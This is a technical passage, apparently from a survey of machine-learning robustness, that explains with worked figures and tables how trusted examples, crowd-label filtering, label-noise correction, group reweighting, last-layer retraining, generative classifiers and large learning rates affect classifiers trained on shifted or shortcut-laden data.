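| Clean share | Candidates | Trusted examples needed |
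|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 219 |
| 5% | 20 | 334 |
| 1% | 100 | 415 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 530 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 645 |

The number of trusted examples needed hardly depends on the clean share. It depends more on the desired precision, since halving t to 0.05 multiplies every number in the last column by four.

This is only an illustration, because the original guarantees cover particular estimation problems. They do not imply that an arbitrary training set with 5 percent clean data yields 20 classifiers, one of them good. Charikar and colleagues mention a construction that works for any learner that needs only k clean examples. It draws groups of k training examples at random and trains on each group. A group is entirely clean with probability cᵏ, so drawing about (1/c)ᵏ groups is likely to produce a clean one. With c = 0.05 and k = 10, that means about 10¹³ candidates. By the formula above,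 choosing among them requires about 1,700 trusted examples, so it would be simpler to train directly on ten trusted examples.

A list is useful only if choosing from it takes fewer trusted examples than learning from scratch. If a class has 1,000 hypotheses and one is perfect, the clean-count bound guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error below 3 percent from 334 trusted examples alone. The untrusted data matter when the hypothesis class is too rich for so few trusted examples to suffice, as with a neural network.

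Recovery may require less additional information when the shift is natural. One shifted distribution with a coherent rule produces two plausible classifiers instead of 20, and the correct one is the one that fits the smaller share of the data. If the shifted scans are grainy and the hospital's are sharp, a few unlabeled scans from the hospital show which group resembles the target. If the two groups contain the same kinds of scan, labels are necessary.

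### When most labelers are wrong

Most of a crowd can be wrong even without an adversary. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, mention a survey question on which more than 60 percent of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Collecting more answers would make a majority vote more certain to return the wrong label.

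Zeng and Shen show how to learn threshold functions, which include linear classifiers, when most of the workers who label the data are adversarial. If one random worker labels each input and a share c of workers is reliable, the error they can guarantee without extra information is about 1 − c. For c = 0.2 this is 80 percent, which is worse than guessing at random between two classes. Their method therefore asks several workers about each input and sometimes consults a trusted labeler.

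In a simplified version, 20 percent of the workers are always right and every worker labels every input. A wrong label can receive at most 80 percent of the votes, so if more than 80 percent agree, they must be right. If 80 percent or fewer agree, the learner asks the trusted labeler and removes everyone who gave the wrong answer. The wrong side always includes at least 20 percent of the original workers and none of the reliable ones, so no unreliable workers are left after at most four such questions.

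The adversarial workers can avoid removal only by agreeing with the reliable ones, and then the labels are correct. As workers are removed, the reliable ones make up a larger share of those who remain, so the threshold for trusting a vote changes.

In the full method, the learner samples workers instead of asking all of them, and the reliable ones may make some mistakes. The number of trusted labels and the average number of crowd labels per input depend on c but not on how much data the task requires. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs if the class contains a perfect hypothesis and an efficient algorithm can learn it from correct labels. It also requires the reliable workers' error rate on every input to be below c/16, or 1.25 percent at c = 0.2, and few human labelers are that accurate on difficult images.

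The advantage over an ordinary training set comes from knowing who gave which labels. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, measure how much such links are worth. In their model, each of many reviewers gives yes-or-no answers about r randomly chosen items, and good reviewers answer each item wrongly with probability p. A fixed number of trusted answers is enough to recover nearly all the true values, however many items there are, provided that the share of good reviewers exceeds

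1 / (2 − 2p)ʳ.

The limit is the familiar one half when each reviewer gives one answer and good reviewers make no mistakes. With ten answers per reviewer, it falls to 1/1,024, or to about 1/357 if good reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time.

Two items have four possible pairs of answers. If 25 percent of reviewers give the correct pair, the others can split evenly among the three wrong pairs, making all four equally common and leaving the learner no way to tell from the data which is correct. If more than 25 percent give the correct pair, at least one wrong pair must fall below 25 percent, and the learner can rule it out. Ruling out answers this way across many pairs of items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner can use the trusted answers to choose among them.

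But the number of reviewers needed grows roughly as the number of items to the power r. For 100 items, that is about a million reviewers at r = 3 and 10²⁰ at r = 10, so the tiny fractions are mostly of theoretical interest.

Meister and Valiant's main example is a natural shift. A company has surveyed many customers about its products and later wants to know what students prefer, but it did not record which customers were students. It could ask some students about a few randomly chosen products and use the old survey to infer the rest. The other customers are not trying to hide the students' preferences, and their answers are very unlikely to make every combination equally common. Some information might remain below the limit, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

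### Correcting labels with a trusted set

Trusted data are most directly useful when the inputs are sound and the label errors follow a regular pattern. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) combine a large set of noisy labels with a small set that experts have checked. For each checked example, the learner has both the noisy label and the correct one.

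Suppose the task is to detect pneumonia, a program labels a share a of the ill patients as healthy, and it labels a share b of the healthy patients as ill. For a given scan, the two probabilities are related by

P(labeled ill) = (1 − a − b) × P(ill) + b.

A patient is more likely ill than healthy when P(labeled ill) is above ½ − (a − b)/2. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.15, this threshold is 0.40. A scan with P(labeled ill) = 0.45 should therefore be classified as ill, although most scans like it are labeled "healthy". Solving the equation gives a true probability of illness of 0.6. The same correction also works for the earlier blurry cats labeled as dogs, where a = 0.3 and b = 0. The threshold falls to 0.35, so the blurry cats are classified correctly even though only 42 percent of the labels are "cat".

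The large noisy set gives an estimate of P(labeled ill), and the checked set gives estimates of the error rates a and b. If every scan in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, the checked set is needed only for those two rates. With 500 checked scans, half of them from ill patients, the standard error of the threshold is about 0.02.

Because the estimates contain errors, the method corrects a label only if the noisy probability is far enough from the threshold. Cross-validation on the checked set determines this margin. In one version, an expert labels the scans within the margin. The other version draws a new label for each of these scans at random in every pass through the data, using the estimated true probability. A scan with a probability of 0.51 is then labeled ill in about half the passes instead of all of them, which keeps the network from becoming too confident.

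Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error bound for the version with expert labels shrinks at the same rate as it would if the large set were correctly labeled. Without the additional expert labels, the bound has another term, which depends on how well the checked set determines the error rates. These rates are much harder to determine when they vary between scans, for example because blurry scans are mislabeled more often. The learner then has to estimate two functions from the checked examples.

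The method reportedly outperformed existing ones in diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. The simulations with constant error rates used 500 checked and 5,000 noisy examples. The rates were at most 0.35 and 0.15, so most labels were still clean. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about training sets in which nearly every label is wrong.

The theory requires a + b to be below 1 for every input, but a trusted set can also help when the sum is above 1. If 95 percent of labels in both classes are reversed, a + b is 1.9 and the factor in the equation is −0.9. A few checked examples would reveal the reversal, and flipping every label would leave only 5 percent of them wrong. An adversary controlling the same 95 percent could do more harm by reversing fewer labels. If it made a + b equal to 1, each noisy label would be equally common in both classes, and even a trusted set would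 not make the noisy labels informative.

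## Reweighting, resampling and retraining to delay the collapse

If a record shows which training examples are clean, the learner can give them more weight. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio of how common such examples are in the target distribution to how common they are in the training set. People rarely know this ratio exactly, so practical methods rely on less, such as a record of which examples are shifted, a group label for each example, or only an assumption about how networks learn shortcuts.

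### When the shifted examples are identified

A learner that knows which examples are shifted can average the two losses separately and minimize

α × (average loss on clean examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on shifted examples).

Ordinary training corresponds to α = 1 − ρ, and α = 1 discards the shifted examples. A larger α reduces the bias towards the shifted distribution, but it also makes the result depend on fewer examples. In the domain adaptation bound, the shift penalty is proportional to 1 − α, and the sampling term is the same as for an unweighted training set of size

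effective sample size = 1 / (α²/n + (1 − α)²/m).

At α = ½ this equals 4nm/(n + m), or 396 for 100 clean and 9,900 shifted examples. It stays below 4n, which is 400 here, however large m is. The table uses the same numbers, and its last column gives the target error of the discriminant from the earlier example with μ = 1 and Δ = 2.

| Weight on clean examples, α | Effective sample size | Target error |
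|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (ordinary training) | 10,000 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 396 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 123 | 16.4% |
| 1 (clean examples only) | 100 | 16.0% |

For the discriminant, one can calculate what the shifted examples are worth. The mean squared distance of its threshold from the best position is (1 − α)²Δ² plus one over the effective sample size. With the best α, this distance is as small as if the learner had

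n + 1/(Δ² + 1/m)

clean examples and nothing else. Any number of shifted examples is therefore worth at most 1/Δ² clean ones. That is about 39 for a shift of 0.16 standard deviations, but only a quarter of one example for a shift of 2. Good weighting prevents the harm, but it can't turn badly shifted data into useful data.

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* found the same pattern in neural networks. On three pairs of image tasks from CIFAR-10 and PACS, searching for the best α gave a lower target error than ordinary training. The best α was always close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the shifted images helped a little. Equal weights (α = ½) kept the error falling on PACS, but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs.

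The weights also affect how best to draw batches. At ρ = 0.99, a random batch of 100 examples contains one clean example on average, and a large α makes each training step depend mostly on that one image. Filling half or three quarters of every batch with clean examples reduced the test error.

These gains depend on knowing which examples are shifted. Without that knowledge, augmentation, pre-training and tuning did not stop the rise in error described earlier, even though the pre-training used 14,000 other images of the target classes. When the shifted images were identified, augmentation and equal weights together made the error fall steadily. Choosing the best α also requires a held-out set of target examples.

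### Balancing labeled groups

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, whether an image's background matches the bird matters more than which distribution the image came from. Suppose 10,000 training images include 100 minority images, and each image has a group label. *Upweighting* divides the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set, so a minority image counts 99 times as much as a majority image. With these weights, the effective sample size is again 396.

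*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the largest average loss of any group. At each step, the usual algorithm measures the groups' losses, raises the weights of groups with high losses and updates the network on the weighted sum of the losses. A difficult group can therefore end up with more weight than an easy one of the same size. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as typically more effective than upweighting.

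Like upweighting in the earlier theorem, group DRO can fail in a network that fits every training example, because hardly any loss is left to weight. In earlier experiments cited by Sagawa and colleagues, both methods helped strongly regularized networks but not standard ones that reached zero training error. The α-weighted networks above are a partial exception, since α still affected their accuracy. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* suggests that α still had an effect because cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero.

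*Subsampling* discards random images from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. It can work where upweighting fails because it changes which rule requires less memorization. Suppose a fifth of the birds are too unclear to recognize. In the full training set, a network that uses the bird has to memorize 2,000 images, while one that uses the background has to memorize only the 100 exceptions. Upweighting changes neither number. Subsampling leaves 200 images, which include about 40 unclear birds and all 100 exceptions to the background rule, so using the bird now takes less memorization.

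On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with over 60 percent for the large upweighted networks described earlier and 25.6 percent for the best small upweighted network. The subsampled network's average error was 11.1 percent, almost the same as the small network's 11.3 percent.

Subsampling kept 3.4 percent of the training images in CelebA and 4.6 percent in Waterbirds. Each dataset has four groups, so the smallest makes up about 0.9 percent of CelebA and 1.2 percent of Waterbirds. In the example with 10,000 images, discarding 98 percent of the data lowers the effective sample size only from 396 to 200. But effective sample size measures only random variation in the weighted loss, and the discarded majority images could also have helped the network learn what birds look like. With ten minority images instead of 100, subsampling would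 leave 20 images, which is very few for training a network from scratch.

*Last-layer retraining* avoids some of this waste. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains the whole network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. All the training images can contribute to the features, and only the held-out set needs group labels.

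DFR depends on an ordinary network learning the core feature even when its last layer relies mainly on the shortcut. Networks pretrained on ImageNet seem to do this. In the XOR example, DFR would not work at the point where training has produced the shortcut but almost none of the XOR feature, because a new last layer can use only the features the network has already learned.

### Finding the minority by its errors

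Without group labels, a learner can use an ordinary network's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the minority. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains one network, gives extra weight to the examples that network misclassifies and trains a second network on the reweighted data. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, using held-out examples and giving more weight to those for which the network assigned the correct label a low probability.

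Ghaznavi and colleagues' method, EVaLS, also retrains the last layer. It takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples from each class in a held-out set. High-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority and low-loss examples from the majority, so the selection is more balanced than the original data.

Most methods choose settings such as k by measuring worst-group accuracy on examples with group labels. EVaLS instead splits each class of a second held-out set into two parts, using an algorithm that looks for parts on which the trained network's predictions relate differently to the labels. It then chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst part. On datasets with shortcuts, the minority share differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average, so the parts were a rough substitute for groups.

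The table shows worst-group accuracy for 50-layer networks pretrained on ImageNet. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured some of the results and took the others from earlier papers. UrbanCars is a set of car images with two shortcuts.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |
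| DFR | Retraining and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| EVaLS, tuned with group labels | Tuning | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

Group labels helped most on Waterbirds and CelebA, where they described the only known shortcut. On UrbanCars, methods that trained with them did worse than EVaLS, probably because the labels covered only one of the two shortcuts. In a separate test, Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with a labeled shortcut and an unlabeled one, which agreed with the class 95 percent of the time. DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 percent lower with labels for one shortcut than with labels for both, a larger drop than EVaLS had.

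EVaLS's tuning method works only if the groups differ in a shortcut that the network uses. On two text datasets whose groups differ only in size, the minority share differed by only about 1 to 2 percentage points between the inferred parts in the classes examined, so knowing which part an example falls in gives almost no information about its group.

### How small can the minority be?

Ghaznavi and colleagues derive a condition for selecting a balanced set by loss. They assume that, within one class, the network's scores follow one normal distribution for the majority and another for the minority. If the minority's scores vary more than the majority's, a balanced selection always exists. Otherwise, one requirement is that the minority's share of the class be at least

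1 / (1 + (s_maj/s_min) × exp(g² / (2(s_maj² − s_min²)))),

where g is the distance between the two mean scores and s_maj and s_min are the standard deviations. At this share, there is exactly one score at which minority examples are as common as majority ones. Below it, the majority outnumbers the minority at every score, so no choice of high-loss and low-loss examples can balance them. For s_maj = 1 and s_min = 0.8, the formula gives:

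| Distance between mean scores | Smallest workable minority share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.3% |

A network that relies more on the shortcut separates the scores further, so the method can find a rarer minority. But the condition concerns proportions in unlimited data. If the minority makes up 0.3 percent of a class, 1,000 held-out images from that class contain only three minority examples, too few to train a last layer on. Ghaznavi and colleagues say that EVaLS may struggle with small datasets for this reason.

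Training loss also stops helping to identify minority examples once a network has memorized them. The large networks of Sagawa and colleagues had zero training error on every group, so there were no training mistakes to use. JTT therefore uses the mistakes of a network trained for only a few passes through the data, while AFR and EVaLS use held-out examples. Stopping early helps only if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature, which is usual but not certain.

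Wrong labels cause a further problem, because they produce high losses too. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images belong to the minority, and 1 percent of all labels are wrong. A network that relies entirely on the background then misclassifies about 150 images, and two thirds of them are mislabeled majority images. Upweighting these images would mostly teach the second network wrong labels.

### Finding the minority by distance

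*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies minority examples from a network's features instead of its mistakes. The method averages the features of each class and treats an example as part of the minority if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. For instance, the features of a waterbird against a land background may be closer to the landbird average.

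In their model, the core feature is 1 or −1, the shortcut is B or −B, and the other features are noise. The distances separate the two groups perfectly if

ρB² > 1.

As before, ρ equals 2 × majority share − 1. The shortcut must be at least 1.41 times as strong as the core feature at ρ = 0.5, but only 1.01 times as strong at ρ = 0.98. Unlike in the condition for EVaLS, a rarer minority is easier to separate, because each class average moves closer to the majority. The minority can still be too rare in a finite data set, since the method skips any class in which it finds no minority examples.

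After finding the groups, the method averages their two mean feature vectors with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centered if the shortcut were uninformative. It then rescales and shifts each feature to bring the examples of a class close to that center, which shrinks features that depend on the shortcut. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from the two groups. Both steps together take seconds once the features are available.

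Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6 to 91.1 percent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 84.3 percent on CelebA. On a collection of chest X-rays it rose from 31.2 to 70.2 percent, close to the 74.5 percent of group DRO, which used group labels. The gains depended on finding the right groups. When Li and colleagues used random examples instead in the feature adjustment, accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0 percent.

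Comparisons between papers can be misleading. Li and colleagues list JTT and AFR as methods that need no group labels, whereas Ghaznavi and colleagues say both use group labels for tuning. Ordinary training also reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4 percent on Waterbirds in one paper and 72.6 percent in the other, so a method's improvement depends partly on which network it starts from.

### Minorities below one percent

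Fazla and Hashemi tested their method on handwritten digits whose color was the shortcut, with a minority share of 0.5 percent. The method trains two networks to measure separately how hard each image's shortcut and core feature are to learn.

While the first network trains, the method repeatedly resets each example's weight to exp(−loss/median loss). The weight is 1 for an example with no loss, 0.37 for one with the median loss, and 0.05 for one with three times the median loss. The easiest examples therefore dominate training, and the network learns mostly the shortcut. To train the second network, the method adds its scores to the logarithms of the first network's probabilities and computes the loss from the sum. Since the first network already supplies the shortcut, the second lowers the loss more by learning something else.

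Examples whose loss stays high throughout the first network's training probably lack the shortcut. The method selects these first, then adds majority examples according to their loss in the second network until it has selected 10 percent of the data. An ordinary network then trains on the selection.

| Training on the colored digits | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images, classes balanced | None | 56.6% |
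| Random 10 percent of images | None | 1.8% |
| All images, groups balanced | Training and tuning | 81.5% |
| Random 10 percent, groups balanced | Selection | 71.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 58.7% |
| DFR | Tuning set | 74.2% |
| JTT | Tuning | 74.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10 percent | None | 83.4% |

The figures for group DRO, DFR and JTT come from other papers, so small differences mean little. The lead over balanced groups is also no larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO does barely better than class-balanced training, as one would expect if the network had fitted every group.

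In the first two rows, training on a random tenth of the data instead of all of it left the minority share about the same but cut the number of minority images to a tenth. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.6 to 1.8 percent. On Waterbirds, the same reduction lowered it from 81.2 to 62.2 percent. A minority share that is adequate for one data set can therefore be far too low for a smaller one.

Fazla and Hashemi's selection cannot have balanced the groups either, because minority images would make up only 5 percent of it even if it contained all of them. Raising their share from 0.5 percent to at most 5 percent was enough to produce the gain, perhaps because the method also chose which majority images to keep. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2 to 91.9 percent but lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 percent.

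### When the minority is absent

If the training data contain no minority examples, computing the missing group's importance weight requires dividing by zero. Unlabeled target images can show that the group exists. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish target images from training images would quickly learn to pick out waterbirds in front of land. But the unlabeled images can't determine whether the correct label is "waterbird" or "landbird", because someone who wanted to classify backgrounds instead of birds could collect the same images.

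Unlabeled images can still reduce the number of labels needed. Li and colleagues mention methods that learn a set of deliberately different classifiers. If two of them agree on all the training data but disagree on many target images, a person could label a few of those images and keep the classifier that gets them right. If one classifier relies on the bird and the other on the background, a single correct label would be enough to choose between them.

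### Generative classifiers

A *generative classifier* learns how likely each image is given its class, P(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class given the image, which an ordinary classifier learns directly. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. To classify an image, they add random noise to it and have the model predict that noise given each possible class. They repeat this with several noise samples and choose the class with the smallest average prediction error.

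This should help because an ordinary classifier learns little from majority images once it has learned the background, whereas a generative model still has to learn what the bird looks like. On one text dataset, the gradients from majority examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed about as large as those from minority examples in the generative one.

The table below compares methods on networks trained from scratch. None of the methods used group labels for training or tuning, so last-layer retraining here balances only the classes.

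| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Last-layer retraining, classes balanced | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

In the earlier table, JTT reached 86.7 percent on Waterbirds with a pretrained network and group labels for tuning. Here it had neither and gained almost nothing. The experiments do not separate the effect of losing pretraining from that of losing the labels, but they show that a method's reported robustness can depend heavily on information from outside its training set.

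Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the generative classifier's advantage. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On the text data, training an ordinary classifier to model the text as well left its worst-group accuracy at about 35 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the generative classifier. But the generative classifier's average accuracy on that data was lower, at 79.8 percent compared with about 91 percent for the ordinary classifier.

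A perfect generative model would still use the shortcut, because Bayes' rule with the correct P(x | y) and class proportions gives exactly the class probabilities of the training distribution. If the birds were as hard to recognize as those in the earlier example, the minority error at ρ = 0.98 would again be 90 percent. Any advantage of generative models must therefore come from what an imperfect model learns from limited data.

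A simulation in the same paper supports this. It compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, at a minority share of 10 percent. When the core feature varied little within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.15 around class means of 1 and −1, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

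A generative classifier also needs more compute as the number of classes grows, because it must run the model for each class, and a diffusion model needs several runs per class. Li and colleagues describe the compute required as impractically high at present.

### Large learning rates

The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move in each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial images with minority shares of 2.5 or 10 percent. They raised the learning rate until training became unstable. Across several types of network, larger rates gave higher accuracy on test data in which the shortcut was uninformative. A pretrained transformer showed the same effect on CelebA.

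Their explanation is that large steps make a network overconfident. Suppose a network uses only the shortcut, and the class it predicts leads the other by a score of s. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) on a majority example and ln(1 + e^s) on a minority one. As s grows, the majority loss shrinks exponentially while the minority loss keeps rising, so the minority's share of the total loss increases:

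| Lead s | Minority share of 2.5% | Minority share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the loss | 0.4% of the loss |
| 3 | 62% | 6% |
| 5 | 95% | 43% |

The two groups' pulls on the shortcut cancel at s = ln(majority share/minority share), which is 3.7 for a minority of 2.5 percent. A network trained with small steps can settle near this point and then memorize the minority examples. A large step can carry the network well past this point, and the minority examples then push the shortcut's weight back down. In effect, training then upweights the minority without needing group labels. Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on the unbiased test data correlated strongly with the highest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

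Training this way requires no group labels, though choosing the best rate for the target distribution may require some target data. Larger rates also improved ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so standard tuning may sometimes lead to a suitable rate without target data.

The mechanism probably weakens as the minority shrinks. At a share of 0.1 percent, the pulls cancel only at a lead of 6.9, so the network has to become much more confident before the minority's pull offsets the majority's. About 90 percent of random batches of 100 examples would also contain no minority example, so most training steps would do nothing to correct the shortcut.
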